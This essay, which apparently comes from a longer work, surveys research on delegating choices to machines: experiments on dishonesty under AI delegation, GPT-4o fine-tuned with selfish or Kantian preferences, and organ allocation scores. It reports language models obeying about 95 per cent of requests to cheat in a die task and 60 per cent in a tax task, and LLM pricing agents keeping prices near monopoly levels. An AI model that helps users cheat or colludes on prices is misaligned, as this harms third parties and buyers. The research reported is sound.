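Delegation made people behave worse in a different kind of task. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to report ten die rolls and paid them the reported number in cents for each roll. The honest total was 35 cents and the maximum was 60.

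In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. A second study with 801 people let those offered a program choose whether to use it. The results were very similar:

| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reporting them personally | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each number | about 75% |
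| Choosing a set of training examples | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The figure for the dial looks worse partly because Köbis and colleagues counted only one of its seven positions, the one furthest towards accuracy, as honest. But their main findings also held when they compared the size of the reported rolls.

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine, so they don't have to admit to themselves that they are cheating, as they would if they wrote "if the roll is 1, report 6".

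In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. They did not ask the machine to cheat significantly more often than the human. But machine agents were more likely to obey requests to cheat, both in this study and in another where people could under-report income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents obeyed about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models obeyed about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may respond differently. Adding an explicit ban on cheating at the end of the user's instructions was the most effective way to make the models refuse.

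### Why the results differ

The interface explains some of the difference between these experiments. De Melo's participants had to decide explicitly whether the car should use the air conditioning, so they could not make a selfish choice indirectly by setting a vague goal. But writing a rule for each die roll is just as explicit, and it still reduced honesty from 95 to 75 per cent.

The temptations and restraints people face probably matter more. Someone sitting in a hot car wants to be comfortable now, and deciding in advance weakens that temptation. Lying about a die roll earns a few cents whether the participant decides now or later. Discomfort about lying is mainly what stops people, and delegation weakens that discomfort rather than the temptation. The starting points also differed. When people reported for themselves, 95 per cent were honest, so delegation was much more able to worsen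 their behaviour than to improve it.

The payoffs matter too. People who chose an agent from a list in Fernández Domingos and colleagues' study favoured those that helped the group. In Köbis and colleagues' study, people who chose an agent based on its past reports of die rolls preferred dishonest ones. An agent that never contributed could help ruin its owner's whole group, whereas a dishonest agent earned its owner more money. To separate these explanations, researchers could run the air-conditioning game with a dial that runs from comfort to the common good.

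The owner of a self-driving car could be pushed towards consideration for other drivers or away from it. Owners who choose at home whether the car should let others merge are not irritated by traffic, which should make them more considerate. But if the car has a single dial marked "arrive sooner", the owner can turn it up without deciding to cut anyone off. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they did not know what the machine would do. For a car, that would mean asking the owner directly whether it should close the gap when someone tries to merge.

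## Language models trained as self-interested or Kantian agents

A dial or a short list of rules can control a machine with one job. But a company might use the same language model to negotiate with suppliers, buy goods and set prices, and the company can't write a rule for every situation in advance. Lu and colleagues tried to give such a model a general preference instead. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to act as the self-interested *homo economicus* and another to act as *homo moralis*, which also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. They tested both copies on games, questions about buying a self-driving car, and setting prices.

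### The homo moralis formula

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull defined *homo moralis* formally in 2013. With two players, the formula is:

utility = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

Kappa (κ) is a weight from 0 to 1. At 0, the agent is purely self-interested, or *homo economicus*. At 1, it ignores what the other player is likely to do and picks the strategy it would want everyone to use. Economists call these preferences Kantian because Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

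In Anna's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 90, 65, 25 and 10, a κ of 0.5 gives her these utilities:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 65 | 37.5 |
| Anna defects | 57.5 | 25 |

She prefers to cooperate in both columns, so she doesn't need to guess what Ben will do. With inequality aversion, she had to be about 79 per cent sure that he would cooperate. But Kantian preferences also make her easy to exploit. If Ben is selfish, he defects and she gets only 10 points, because the moral term changes her utility but not her earnings.

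Anna cooperates whatever she expects of Ben if her κ is above about 0.38, and always defects if it is below about 0.27. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated κ at 0.10 for their subjects, alongside the weights for guilt and envy. Based on the Kantian term alone, a typical person would therefore defect in Anna's game.

### How GPT-4o plays without training

Van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects made choices in 18 short games. Lu and colleagues gave the same games to GPT-4o, 50 times each:

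- **Prisoner's dilemmas:** the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.
- **Trust games:** the first player can settle for 30 points each or trust the second player, who then either shares the gains or keeps most of them.
- **Ultimatum games:** the first player proposes an equal or unequal split of 100 points. The second player can reject an unequal split, which leaves both with 10.

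In each game, the model stated what it would do in both positions and predicted what other players would do.

GPT-4o was far more cooperative than people. It trusted the other player in 97 per cent of trust games and shared the gains in 95 per cent, compared with 44 and 33 per cent for people. In the prisoner's dilemmas, between 18 and 43 per cent of people cooperated as first mover, depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o's rate stayed between 94 and 100 per cent. Raising the value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000 hardly changed its choices. GPT-4o almost always cooperated first, even though it predicted that only 53 per cent of other players would.

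When Lu and colleagues fitted van Leeuwen and Alger's model to these choices, they estimated a κ of only 0.05 but a guilt weight of 0.61. The guilt weight is more than twice the human estimate and high enough for Anna to return Ben's cooperation. GPT-4o's cooperation therefore looks more like a dislike of being ahead than like Kantian reasoning. Lu and colleagues warn that these numbers only summarise GPT-4o's choices and do not describe what happens inside it.

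GPT-4o's play also depended on the wording of the instructions. Lu and colleagues had rewritten the instructions for human players in a format meant for a language model. GPT-4o cooperated after a defection 2 per cent of the time with the rewritten version and 95 per cent of the time with the original. The researchers consider the overall pattern similar, but a player that forgives nearly every defection is much easier to exploit than one that forgives almost none.

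### Describing a preference in the prompt

Before any training, Lu and colleagues added a few sentences about the preference to GPT-4o's instructions. In one version, they told it to be purely self-interested and earn as many points as possible. In the other, they told it to also consider whether its action would lead to good outcomes if the other player did the same. The table shows how often GPT-4o cooperated in the prisoner's dilemmas under each version.

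| | As first mover | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, told to be self-interested | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, told to be moral | 99% | 99% | 0% |

The self-interested instruction clearly failed: GPT-4o, moving second, returned cooperation every time and cooperated with a third of defectors. A second mover who wants only points should always defect, since the other player can't respond. The moral instruction produced almost the same play as no instruction.

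This is weak evidence against prompting in general. The instructions did not include the formula or any worked examples, and Lu and colleagues limited each answer to 20 characters, so the model had no room to compare payoffs before choosing. A longer prompt that let the model calculate might have worked much better. Lu and colleagues accept that more elaborate prompts might produce the desired behaviour, but argue that these would amount to writing decision rules for each situation.

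### Four hundred worked examples

To train each agent, Lu and colleagues generated 400 prisoner's dilemmas with whole-number payoffs between 0 and 100 and worked out the agent's best strategy in each one.

The best strategy depends on what the agent expects of others. Lu and colleagues took these expectations from van Leeuwen and Alger's subjects, who on average predicted that 33 per cent of players would cooperate when moving first, 28 per cent would cooperate in response to cooperation and 11 per cent would cooperate after a defection.

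One of their examples has T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. *Homo economicus* reasons as follows:

1. As second mover after cooperation, it gets 90 by defecting and 81 by cooperating, so it defects.
2. As second mover after a defection, it gets 38 by defecting and 34 by cooperating, so it defects again.
3. As first mover, it expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting, so it cooperates.

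It therefore cooperates only as first mover, because the other player may then cooperate in return. *Homo moralis* has to compare whole strategies, because its moral term depends on the outcome when both players use the same one. Each player is equally likely to move first or second, so the payoffs below are averages over the two positions.

| Strategy | Own expected payoff | Payoff if both use it | Utility at κ = 0.5 |
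|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |
| Cooperate first, never return cooperation | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate first, return cooperation | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |

When *homo moralis* returns cooperation, its actual payoff falls by 1.5 points on average, but the payoff it would get if everyone did the same rises from 62 to 81. In this game, returning cooperation is worthwhile for any κ above about 0.07, including the human estimate of 0.10. Lu and colleagues trained their Kantian agent with a κ of 0.5, five times the human estimate.

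They chose 320 of the 400 games so that the agent's best strategy differed from that of the other types they considered, such as altruists and people who dislike inequality. This was meant to teach the model one specific preference, but it also gave the self-interested agent unusually many games in which it benefits from cooperating first.

### Play after training

The copy trained as *homo economicus* cooperated as first mover in every run and never cooperated as second mover. A selfish player should defect as second mover, but usually shouldn't cooperate as first mover. Under the expectations used in training, cooperating first earns more than defecting in only one of the six test games. Under the trained model's own predictions about other players, defecting would have earned more in all six. Lu and colleagues suggest that the selection of training games caused the first-mover cooperation.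 The model seems to have learned to cooperate first as a habit, regardless of the expected payoff.

The copy trained as *homo moralis* cooperated as first mover 98 per cent of the time and returned cooperation 89 per cent of the time. Most of the exceptions came from one game, with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, where it returned cooperation only 32 per cent of the time. This fits the formula, because each player gets 45 if both cooperate, but they get 90 and 10, an average of 50, if one exploits the other. An agent that is equally likely to be in either position does better on average when everyone follows the exploitative strategy. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's inequality-averse player, *homo moralis* does not object to inequality as such.

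The training carried over less well to the other two kinds of game. In the trust games, the self-interested copy shared the gains 55 per cent of the time, although it always lost points by doing so. In a version without cues about the agent's identity, it shared 9 per cent of the time, so details of the set-up seem to affect the result. The training made GPT-4o less self-interested in the most unequal ultimatum game, where it could accept 15 points or reject the offer and get 10. The trained copy rejected the offer every time, whereas the untrained model accepted it in about half of the runs.

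The Kantian copy rejected the same offer 98 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues say that a Kantian player would propose an unequal split and accept any offer, but their model always proposed an equal split and rejected about half of the unequal offers.

Fitting the preference model again gives a rough measure of how close the training came to its targets:

| | Target κ | Estimated κ | Target guilt | Estimated guilt |
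|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested copy | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Kantian copy | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.44 |

The Kantian copy came fairly close to its target κ but kept most of GPT-4o's original guilt. The self-interested copy lost much of the guilt, but its κ rose from 0.05 to 0.17, further from the target. Lu and colleagues suggest that the games may reveal little about κ when an agent expects others to act as it does, or that 400 examples may be too few.

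They also checked whether the training had made the model worse in other ways. Its accuracy on short factual questions barely changed, and its score for resisting attempts to get round its safety rules rose from 0.22 to 0.84. It is unclear why prisoner's dilemmas would have such a large effect, and the test used only 100 harmful requests, so other models may not show the same improvement.

### Buying a self-driving car

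Lu and colleagues next put questions from two of Bonnefon and colleagues' 2016 surveys to the untrained model and both trained copies, 200 times each. GPT-4o often refused to answer at first, so they added a message saying the experiment was hypothetical and nobody would be harmed.

In study one, where a car must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians, all three versions answered in every run that sacrificing the passenger was the moral choice. Their answers in study three, about buying a car, varied more. The table shows the average likelihood of purchase on a scale from 0 to 100.

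| | GPT-4o | Self-interested copy | Kantian copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian car, with a family member | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Utilitarian car, with a coworker | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Protective car, with a family member | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Protective car, with a coworker | 21 | 1 | 2 |

Unlike the human participants, none of the three preferred the protective car. (Lu and colleagues give 182 as the number of human participants in both studies, but study three had 259.)

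They do not work out which car each formula implies, but the answer follows from the earlier calculation about Anna's crash. In that crash, with ten pedestrians, choosing a protective car adds 1/11 to her chance of survival, but her chance is 9/11 higher if everyone has a utilitarian car than if everyone has a protective one. *Homo moralis* therefore buys the utilitarian car if κ × 9/11 is greater than (1 − κ) × 1/11, which is true when κ is above 1/10.

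With n pedestrians, the threshold is 1/n. For a single pedestrian, κ would have to exceed 1, so no *homo moralis* would buy the utilitarian car. For five, the threshold is 0.2. Study three had two passengers and twenty pedestrians, so the threshold is again 0.1 (2/20). This happens to equal van Leeuwen and Alger's estimate of κ for people, so a typical person would be undecided between the two cars. But their estimate comes from games played for small sums of money, and people may weigh their own lives differently.

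The only clear prediction that could have distinguished the two trained copies failed. *Homo economicus* has a κ of 0, so it should always buy the protective car. But the self-interested copy's answers showed almost no interest in that car with either companion, and a strong willingness to buy the utilitarian one when riding with a coworker. The Kantian copy favoured the utilitarian car, as the formula predicts for a κ of 0.5, but the untrained model already favoured it by a wide margin.

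The self-interested copy's ratings with a family member look more like an erratic response to an unfamiliar question than a selfish preference. Lu and colleagues interpret its answers as a preference that depends on personal stakes, since its average rating of the utilitarian car fell from 88 with a coworker to 20 with a family member. But the standard deviation for the family-member ratings is 40.1, the largest possible for 200 answers with an average of 20, so the model must have answered 100 in 40 runs and 0 in the other 160. It rated the protective car at 0 in every run, which means it rated both cars at 0 in four runs out of five.

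Two things probably contributed to the failure. The training defined self-interest in terms of points, but the car questions contain no points, so the model had to recognise its own survival as a payoff. GPT-4o had also already gone through OpenAI's safety training, which may push it towards minimising deaths in any life-and-death question. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and say their fine-tuning probably shifts behaviour only within a narrow range set by that earlier training.

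### Setting prices

The last test was a market with two sellers of similar products that cost $1 per unit to make. In every round, both sellers choose a price, and each loses customers by charging more than the other. When both charge the competitive price of $1.47, neither can earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. Their combined profit is largest when both charge the monopoly price of $1.93.

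If the sellers could choose only between these two prices, the formulas that Lu and colleagues use for demand and profit would give each of them the following profit per round:

| | The other charges $1.47 | The other charges $1.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge $1.47 | 22.2 | 36.8 |
| Charge $1.93 | 11.5 | 33.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price counts as cooperating. The buyers are not players, so the table leaves out what happens to them. When both sellers raise the price from $1.47 to $1.93, their combined profit rises by about 23. Buyers lose about 39, because those who still buy pay more and others go without. Unlike cooperation among drivers, which can shorten everyone's journey, cooperation between sellers takes money from buyers, who have no say in it, and reduces the total value of the trade. Competition authorities therefore want sellers to keep competing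 on price.

Real sellers meet repeatedly, so they can keep prices high without any agreement by punishing price cuts. Lu and colleagues ran each pair of models three times, for 300 rounds each time. In each round, each model received recent prices and profits along with its own notes. The researchers also gave it one of two prompts, both with instructions to maximise the user's long-run profit. The profit-focused prompt included a warning against anything that would undermine profitability. The competitive prompt encouraged riskier experiments and included a reminder that undercutting the other seller usually increases sales.

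The average prices over the last 20 rounds were:

| Pair of sellers | Profit-focused prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained models | $1.84 | $1.53 |
| Two self-interested copies | $1.73 | $1.48 |
| Two Kantian copies | $1.64 | $1.44 |

GPT-4o without fine-tuning kept prices closest to the monopoly level. Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered prices, and the Kantian copies set them slightly below the competitive level under the competitive prompt. Lu and colleagues suggest that such fine-tuning could make unspoken collusion less likely.

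However, the Kantian copies charged less than the self-interested ones under both prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. The moral term is what a seller would earn if the other seller charged the same price, and it is highest at $1.93. In a single round, two *homo moralis* sellers with a κ of 0.5 would each charge about $1.71, compared with $1.47 for two selfish ones. This calculation is not in Lu and colleagues' paper, and repeated play could raise the selfish price too.

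Lu and colleagues describe the low prices as consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. That would make sense if "everyone" included the buyers, but their training formula counts only the players. A formula meant to make a Kantian seller protect buyers would have to include the buyers' payoffs, for example by having the seller imagine an equal chance of being the buyer or the seller.

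The prompt mattered at least as much as the training. Switching from the profit-focused prompt to the competitive one lowered prices by 20 to 31 cents, whereas the largest difference between models under the same prompt was 20 cents. A company could therefore undo much of the effect of training by rewording its instructions. The Kantian copies were the least sensitive to the prompt, but the evidence is limited. Each average comes from three runs, and prices within a run depend on earlier prices, so 20 rounds provide much less evidence than 20 separate experiments would.

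Lu and colleagues also paired a Kantian copy with a self-interested one. Under the profit-focused prompt, the Kantian copy charged $1.68 on average and the self-interested one $1.66. The Kantian copy tended to settle on a price and keep it, which let its rival keep prices high and earn more. A seller that rarely changes its price can support high prices without intending to, because the other seller risks little by matching it.

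### Putting the moral term in the reward

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, rewarded moral behaviour and let the model find a strategy through reinforcement learning, whereas Lu and colleagues showed their model the right answers. They used Gemma2-2b-it, which is small enough to run on a personal device, and had it play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In their main experiments, its opponent played tit for tat, which copies the other player's previous move.

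They compared four rewards:

| Reward | What the model receives in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points |
| Rule-based | −3 if it defects after the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together |
| Selfish with a rule | Its own points, minus 3 if it defects after the opponent cooperated |

Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating always raises the total by 2, so the model should cooperate even with someone who never does. A prosocial car is easy to exploit for the same reason. The rule-based reward allows the model to defect against defectors. With the combined reward, defecting gains the model 1 point in any round but loses it 3 if the opponent has just cooperated, so its best move is to copy the opponent's last one, as tit for tat does.

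Training largely produced the intended behaviour. The model with the rule-based reward almost never defected against a cooperator, and the utilitarian one reached mutual cooperation. The model with the combined reward cooperated about half the time overall, but learned not to defect against cooperators. Tennant and colleagues also gave some models selfish rewards for the first half of the 1,000 training episodes and moral rewards for the second half. In later tests, these models played much like those given only moral rewards.

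The selfish model learned to defect, which was a poor result even for a selfish player. Against tit for tat, constant cooperation earns 3 points a round, while constant defection earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. The model probably learned to defect because its reward counted only the points from the current round. A designer who encodes self-interest must also decide how much weight the machine gives to future rewards, since a machine that considers only immediate rewards can recreate the dilemma where one that gives more weight to later rewards would cooperate.

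Tennant and colleagues tested what the models had learned on four other games with new names for the moves. The rule against defecting on cooperators carried over well. But the utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, including in a game where the two players earn the most in total by defecting. It had learned to cooperate, which maximised the total in the training game. The self-interested copy of GPT-4o, which cooperated first whether or not this was in its interest, seems to have made a similar mistake.

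The models also came to rely on the names of the moves. During training, "action1" always meant cooperating and "action2" defecting, and when the researchers swapped these meanings in a test, the models could not adjust. They also tended to repeat their trained pattern of choices in unrelated prompts that mentioned the same names but gave no payoffs. Varying the names and the games during training might prevent this.

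Tennant and colleagues point out that the rule is easier to use outside the laboratory than the utilitarian reward. To follow the rule, the machine only has to store the other player's last move, while the utilitarian reward requires data or an estimate of what the other player receives. But like the *homo moralis* formula, the rule ignores effects on people outside the game. A seller that never undercuts a rival who has kept its price high follows the rule perfectly, even though buyers pay more as a result.

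Both methods start from a preference that a researcher has written down. Developers can also fine-tune models on human judgements of fairness. They then don't need to choose a formula, but the resulting preference is harder to state.

### Newer models and actual people

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, normally answers without reasoning through a problem first. Many newer models do reason first, and this seems to change how they play. Lu and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, on their games without any extra training. In the prisoner's dilemmas, they cooperated as first mover in only 1 to 2 per cent of runs. They almost never trusted the other player in the trust games, and they accepted every offer in the ultimatum games. Overall, they behaved more like *homo economicus* than did the copy of GPT-4o trained to act that way.

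Research on individual choices suggests a similar pattern. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models from several families made more consistent choices when they reasoned first. One test of consistency is whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3 almost always chose the option with the higher expected value, whether that was a sure sum or a gamble. It still strongly avoided gambles with unknown odds, so it did not fit the theory completely. These tests involved no other players, and a model that maximises its expected winnings in a lottery might still be generous to someone else.

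If reasoning models tend towards self-interest in games, training them to be selfish would change little, and a designer who wants cooperation would have to overcome that tendency. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-4o, which was already cooperative, so we can't tell from their results whether 400 examples could make a reasoning model behave like *homo moralis*.

A consistent default can also be easy to disturb. When Tak and colleagues told models to imagine feeling even mild fear, the models stopped gambling, however favourable the odds. People who are afraid also take fewer risks, but they still respond to the odds. If an agent that negotiates or sets prices reacts the same way as the models, the other side could try to change its preferences through the emotional tone of a message.

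*Homo economicus* and *homo moralis* are also simplified characters, and an owner may want a machine that acts on the owner's own preferences. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) proposed a way to give a model the attitude to risk that fits a description of a person. They fine-tuned models on pairs of statements, one that suited the person's attitude and one that did not, but they had a language model guess that attitude from the description. In their tests with 400 invented people, Llama3-8B classified 94.5 per cent of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5 per cent of the men. A model trained on such guesses could invest a woman's money according to a stereotype, and asking her about her attitude to risk would be more accurate.

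## Organ transplants: turning surveyed preferences into priority scores

Asking people what they want is more accurate than guessing, but someone still has to turn their answers into numbers a machine can use. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues did this for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). In these exchanges, an algorithm helps decide which patients receive a kidney from a living donor. The researchers asked members of the public which patients should come first and used the answers to break ties, but tested their system only in simulation. The United States has used a points score to rank patients waiting for a lung transplant since 2023, and later changes to the score show problems that a survey can't reveal.

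### How a kidney exchange works

Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. Blood type is a common reason. Type O donors can give to anyone and type AB patients can receive from anyone, but type A donors can't give to type B patients, or type B donors to type A patients. In a kidney exchange, incompatible pairs trade donors. If Anna's donor is compatible with Ben and Ben's donor is compatible with Anna, both patients can have a transplant.

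Larger cycles are also possible, usually with a limit of two to four pairs. Hospitals perform all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, because a donor whose own patient already had a kidney could otherwise back out. This removes the temptation to defect without changing anyone's preferences. An exchange can also start with an altruistic donor who gives to one patient. That patient's donor then gives to the next patient, and so on in a chain.

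The exchange's software looks for the combination of cycles and chains that gives the best result, with no donor giving twice. If every transplant counts equally, the best combination is the one with the most transplants. Often, several combinations tie. In Freedman and colleagues' simplest example, one patient has type A blood and a type B donor, and two others each have type B blood and a type A donor. The first pair can trade with either of the others but not both, so two patients receive kidneys and one of the type B patients goes without. The standard algorithm may choose either trade, depending on the details of the software.

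Freedman and colleagues use preferences only to settle such ties. If one combination helps three patients and another helps two, their algorithm chooses the three, whoever the patients are. Their survey asked people to compare one patient with another, so it doesn't show whether anyone would give up two less favoured patients to save one they preferred.

### What the public thought should count

In the first survey, 100 people recruited through Mechanical Turk read about the kidney waiting list. Each named four attributes of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and dropped those that the US system already used, such as medical compatibility. The most common of the rest were:

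| Attribute | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that people are thought to control, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| Other health problems unrelated to the kidneys | 44 | 9 |
| Having dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

Freedman and colleagues kept the first three. The numbers measure how many people thought of each attribute, which isn't the same as how many would approve of using it. The researchers point out that many more than nine people might have said yes if asked directly about criminal records. The survey also gave age as an example of an attribute, which probably increased the number who mentioned it.

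A further 289 people then compared imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients, who can be paired in 28 ways. Every participant saw all the pairs and chose which patient in each should receive a single kidney.

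### From choices to scores

The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the 8,092 choices into scores. In this model, the chance that one patient is chosen over another is that patient's score divided by the sum of the two scores. The researchers found the scores that best fit the choices, with the most popular patient's score set at 1.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
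|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

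For example, the model predicts that 70 per cent of people would choose the second patient over the third, since 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103) is about 0.70. The scores measure how widely people share a preference, but give little information about how strong it is. The first patient's score is more than four times the second's, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important.

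The ranking is least certain where age and drinking conflict. The third patient is a young heavy drinker and the fourth is an old light drinker. The model predicts a split of only 60 to 40 between them. The fifth and sixth patients differ in the same way and have the same predicted split.

The researchers also estimated the scores from the attributes, so that each drawback multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor. The published list seems to swap the scores within three pairs of patients, since the scores it gives patients with two drawbacks don't match the product of the factors. With these corrected, skin cancer multiplies the score by 0.29, heavy drinking by 0.13 and being 70 by 0.09. The ranking is then the same as in the table, so a simple formula describes the pooled choices well.

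### Who gained and who lost

The adapted algorithm runs twice. The first run finds the largest possible number of transplants. The second run considers only combinations that reach this number and chooses the one whose patients have the highest total score.

Freedman and colleagues compared the adapted algorithm with the standard one in 20 simulations of five years each. Pairs joined and left the exchange every day, and half of the proposed matches fell through, as many do in reality. Both algorithms matched about 61.7 per cent of pairs overall. The standard one matched each of the eight kinds of patient at about that rate, whereas the adapted one matched the most popular kind nearly twice as often as the least popular. The adapted algorithm therefore helped some patients by matching others less often.

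Almost all of the effect was on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. These patients were much more likely to be matched if they had a high score and much less likely if they had a low one. Other pairs had about the same chance as before. A 70-year-old with type O blood who used to drink heavily is therefore at a disadvantage because of both blood type and score.

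The exact scores made little difference. When the researchers replaced them with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the algorithm matched almost the same share of each kind of patient. The size of the gaps between scores can matter in principle. Suppose one combination of transplants saves a patient of the most popular kind and one of the least popular, while another saves two of the second most popular kind. The original scores favor the first combination by 1.003 to 0.473, but the nearly equal ones favor the second by 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases seem to have had little effect overall. This helps designers, because a survey gives better evidence about the order of the patients than about the gaps between them.

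Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. Their participants may not represent the public, and they knew little about things like the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. Participants also read about the waiting list, where patients compete for kidneys from a common supply, whereas in an exchange every patient brings a donor. Some people might think that a heavy drinker whose sister is giving up a kidney has as good a claim as anyone else.

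### The US lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), overseen by the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States. Until March 2023, the rules sorted lung patients into ranked groups. One group, according to HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, was patients with the same blood type as the donor who were within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital. A patient one mile outside that radius could rank behind everyone inside it, no matter how ill that patient was.

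The new system, called continuous distribution, has no groups. Each patient gets a single score out of 100 for each lung offer. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original maximum points and those that have applied since 7 May 2026:

| Component | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
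| Blood type that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

An OPTN committee chose these components after what Valapour and colleagues describe as lengthy deliberation and engagement with people involved in transplantation. These people knew far more about transplants than Freedman and colleagues' participants, but they also had more at stake. A hospital far from most donors has reason to want a low weight on distance, and patients have reason to favour whatever would raise their own scores.

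A patient's ranking depends on both the weights and the formulas that turn the patient's condition into points for each component. People who agree that urgency and survival should count equally therefore still have to choose the formulas. Under the 2023 rules, an adult who would die immediately without a transplant received all 25 points for urgency, but one expected to live for half of the coming year received only about 4. Survival after a transplant earned 5 points for each expected year, up to five years.

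### What the lung score's designers had to correct

Early analyses of the score report higher transplant rates, according to Krynychka and Hartwig (2026) in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*. But within seven months, OPTN changed how the score treats blood type. Patients with type O blood can normally receive only type O lungs, which patients of other blood types can also receive. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha writes that the transplant rate for type O patients fell further after March 2023 than simulations had predicted, because the score no longer gave priority to patients with the same blood type as the donor. In September 2023, OPTN raised type O patients' points for blood type to 5, and Sinha says their transplant rate improved.

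The designers had misjudged the effects of the weights, so this correction was necessary even if people's views about fairness had not changed. Asking more people about their values would not have revealed the mistake.

The 2026 change was instead meant to reduce the number of organs offered out of order. The organisations that recover organs from donors are supposed to offer them to patients in order of score, but they sometimes skip down the list, for instance to place a lung quickly. In October 2025, HRSA documented a rise in such offers that coincided with the new lung score. OPTN responded in November with an emergency decision to give closeness more weight. It hoped that shorter journeys and fewer hospitals at the top of the list would make the order easier to follow.

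The increase from 10 to 15 points looks modest, but OPTN also replaced the formula for distance, and the published formulas give these results:

| Distance from the donor's hospital (nautical miles) | Points in 2023 | Points in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 250 | 8.6 | 12.9 |
| 400 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| 700 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.8 |

A patient 1,000 miles away used to get a little over 1 point less than a patient 400 miles away. The difference is now 9 points, nearly twice what a patient can gain for having type O blood. Suppose a patient 1,000 miles away is expected to live 73 days of the coming year without a transplant and three years with one. Another, 400 miles away, is expected to live 292 days of the coming year without one and four and a half years with one. If they are otherwise alike, the sicker patient comes first under the 2023 rules, by 34.8 points to 31.9. Under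 the 2026 rules, the closer patient comes first, by 34.9 to 29.9.

Patient groups object to how OPTN made this change as well as to its effects. In a letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other groups say that the change went against the unanimous advice of OPTN's own lung committee, and that the problem of skipped patients had largely resolved itself. In another public comment, two directors of Tampa General Hospital's lung transplant programme argue that the change will hurt older patients with scarred lungs. These patients already lose points for their shorter expected survival, and may depend on lungs from further away.

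The objection about process is hard to dismiss, because OPTN had consulted widely on the original balance between medical need and distance but changed it before asking for public comment. However, patients don't benefit from the agreed weights if hospitals and procurement organisations don't follow the ranking. An organisation may save time by skipping down the list, but if enough of them do it, the ranking has little effect on who gets an organ. Several commenters ask for better enforcement, which would address this free-riding without changing anyone's priority.

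HRSA (2026) took comments on the new weights until 3 July 2026. The weights expire twelve months after taking effect unless OPTN's board adopts, amends or replaces them.

### The stalled plan for kidneys
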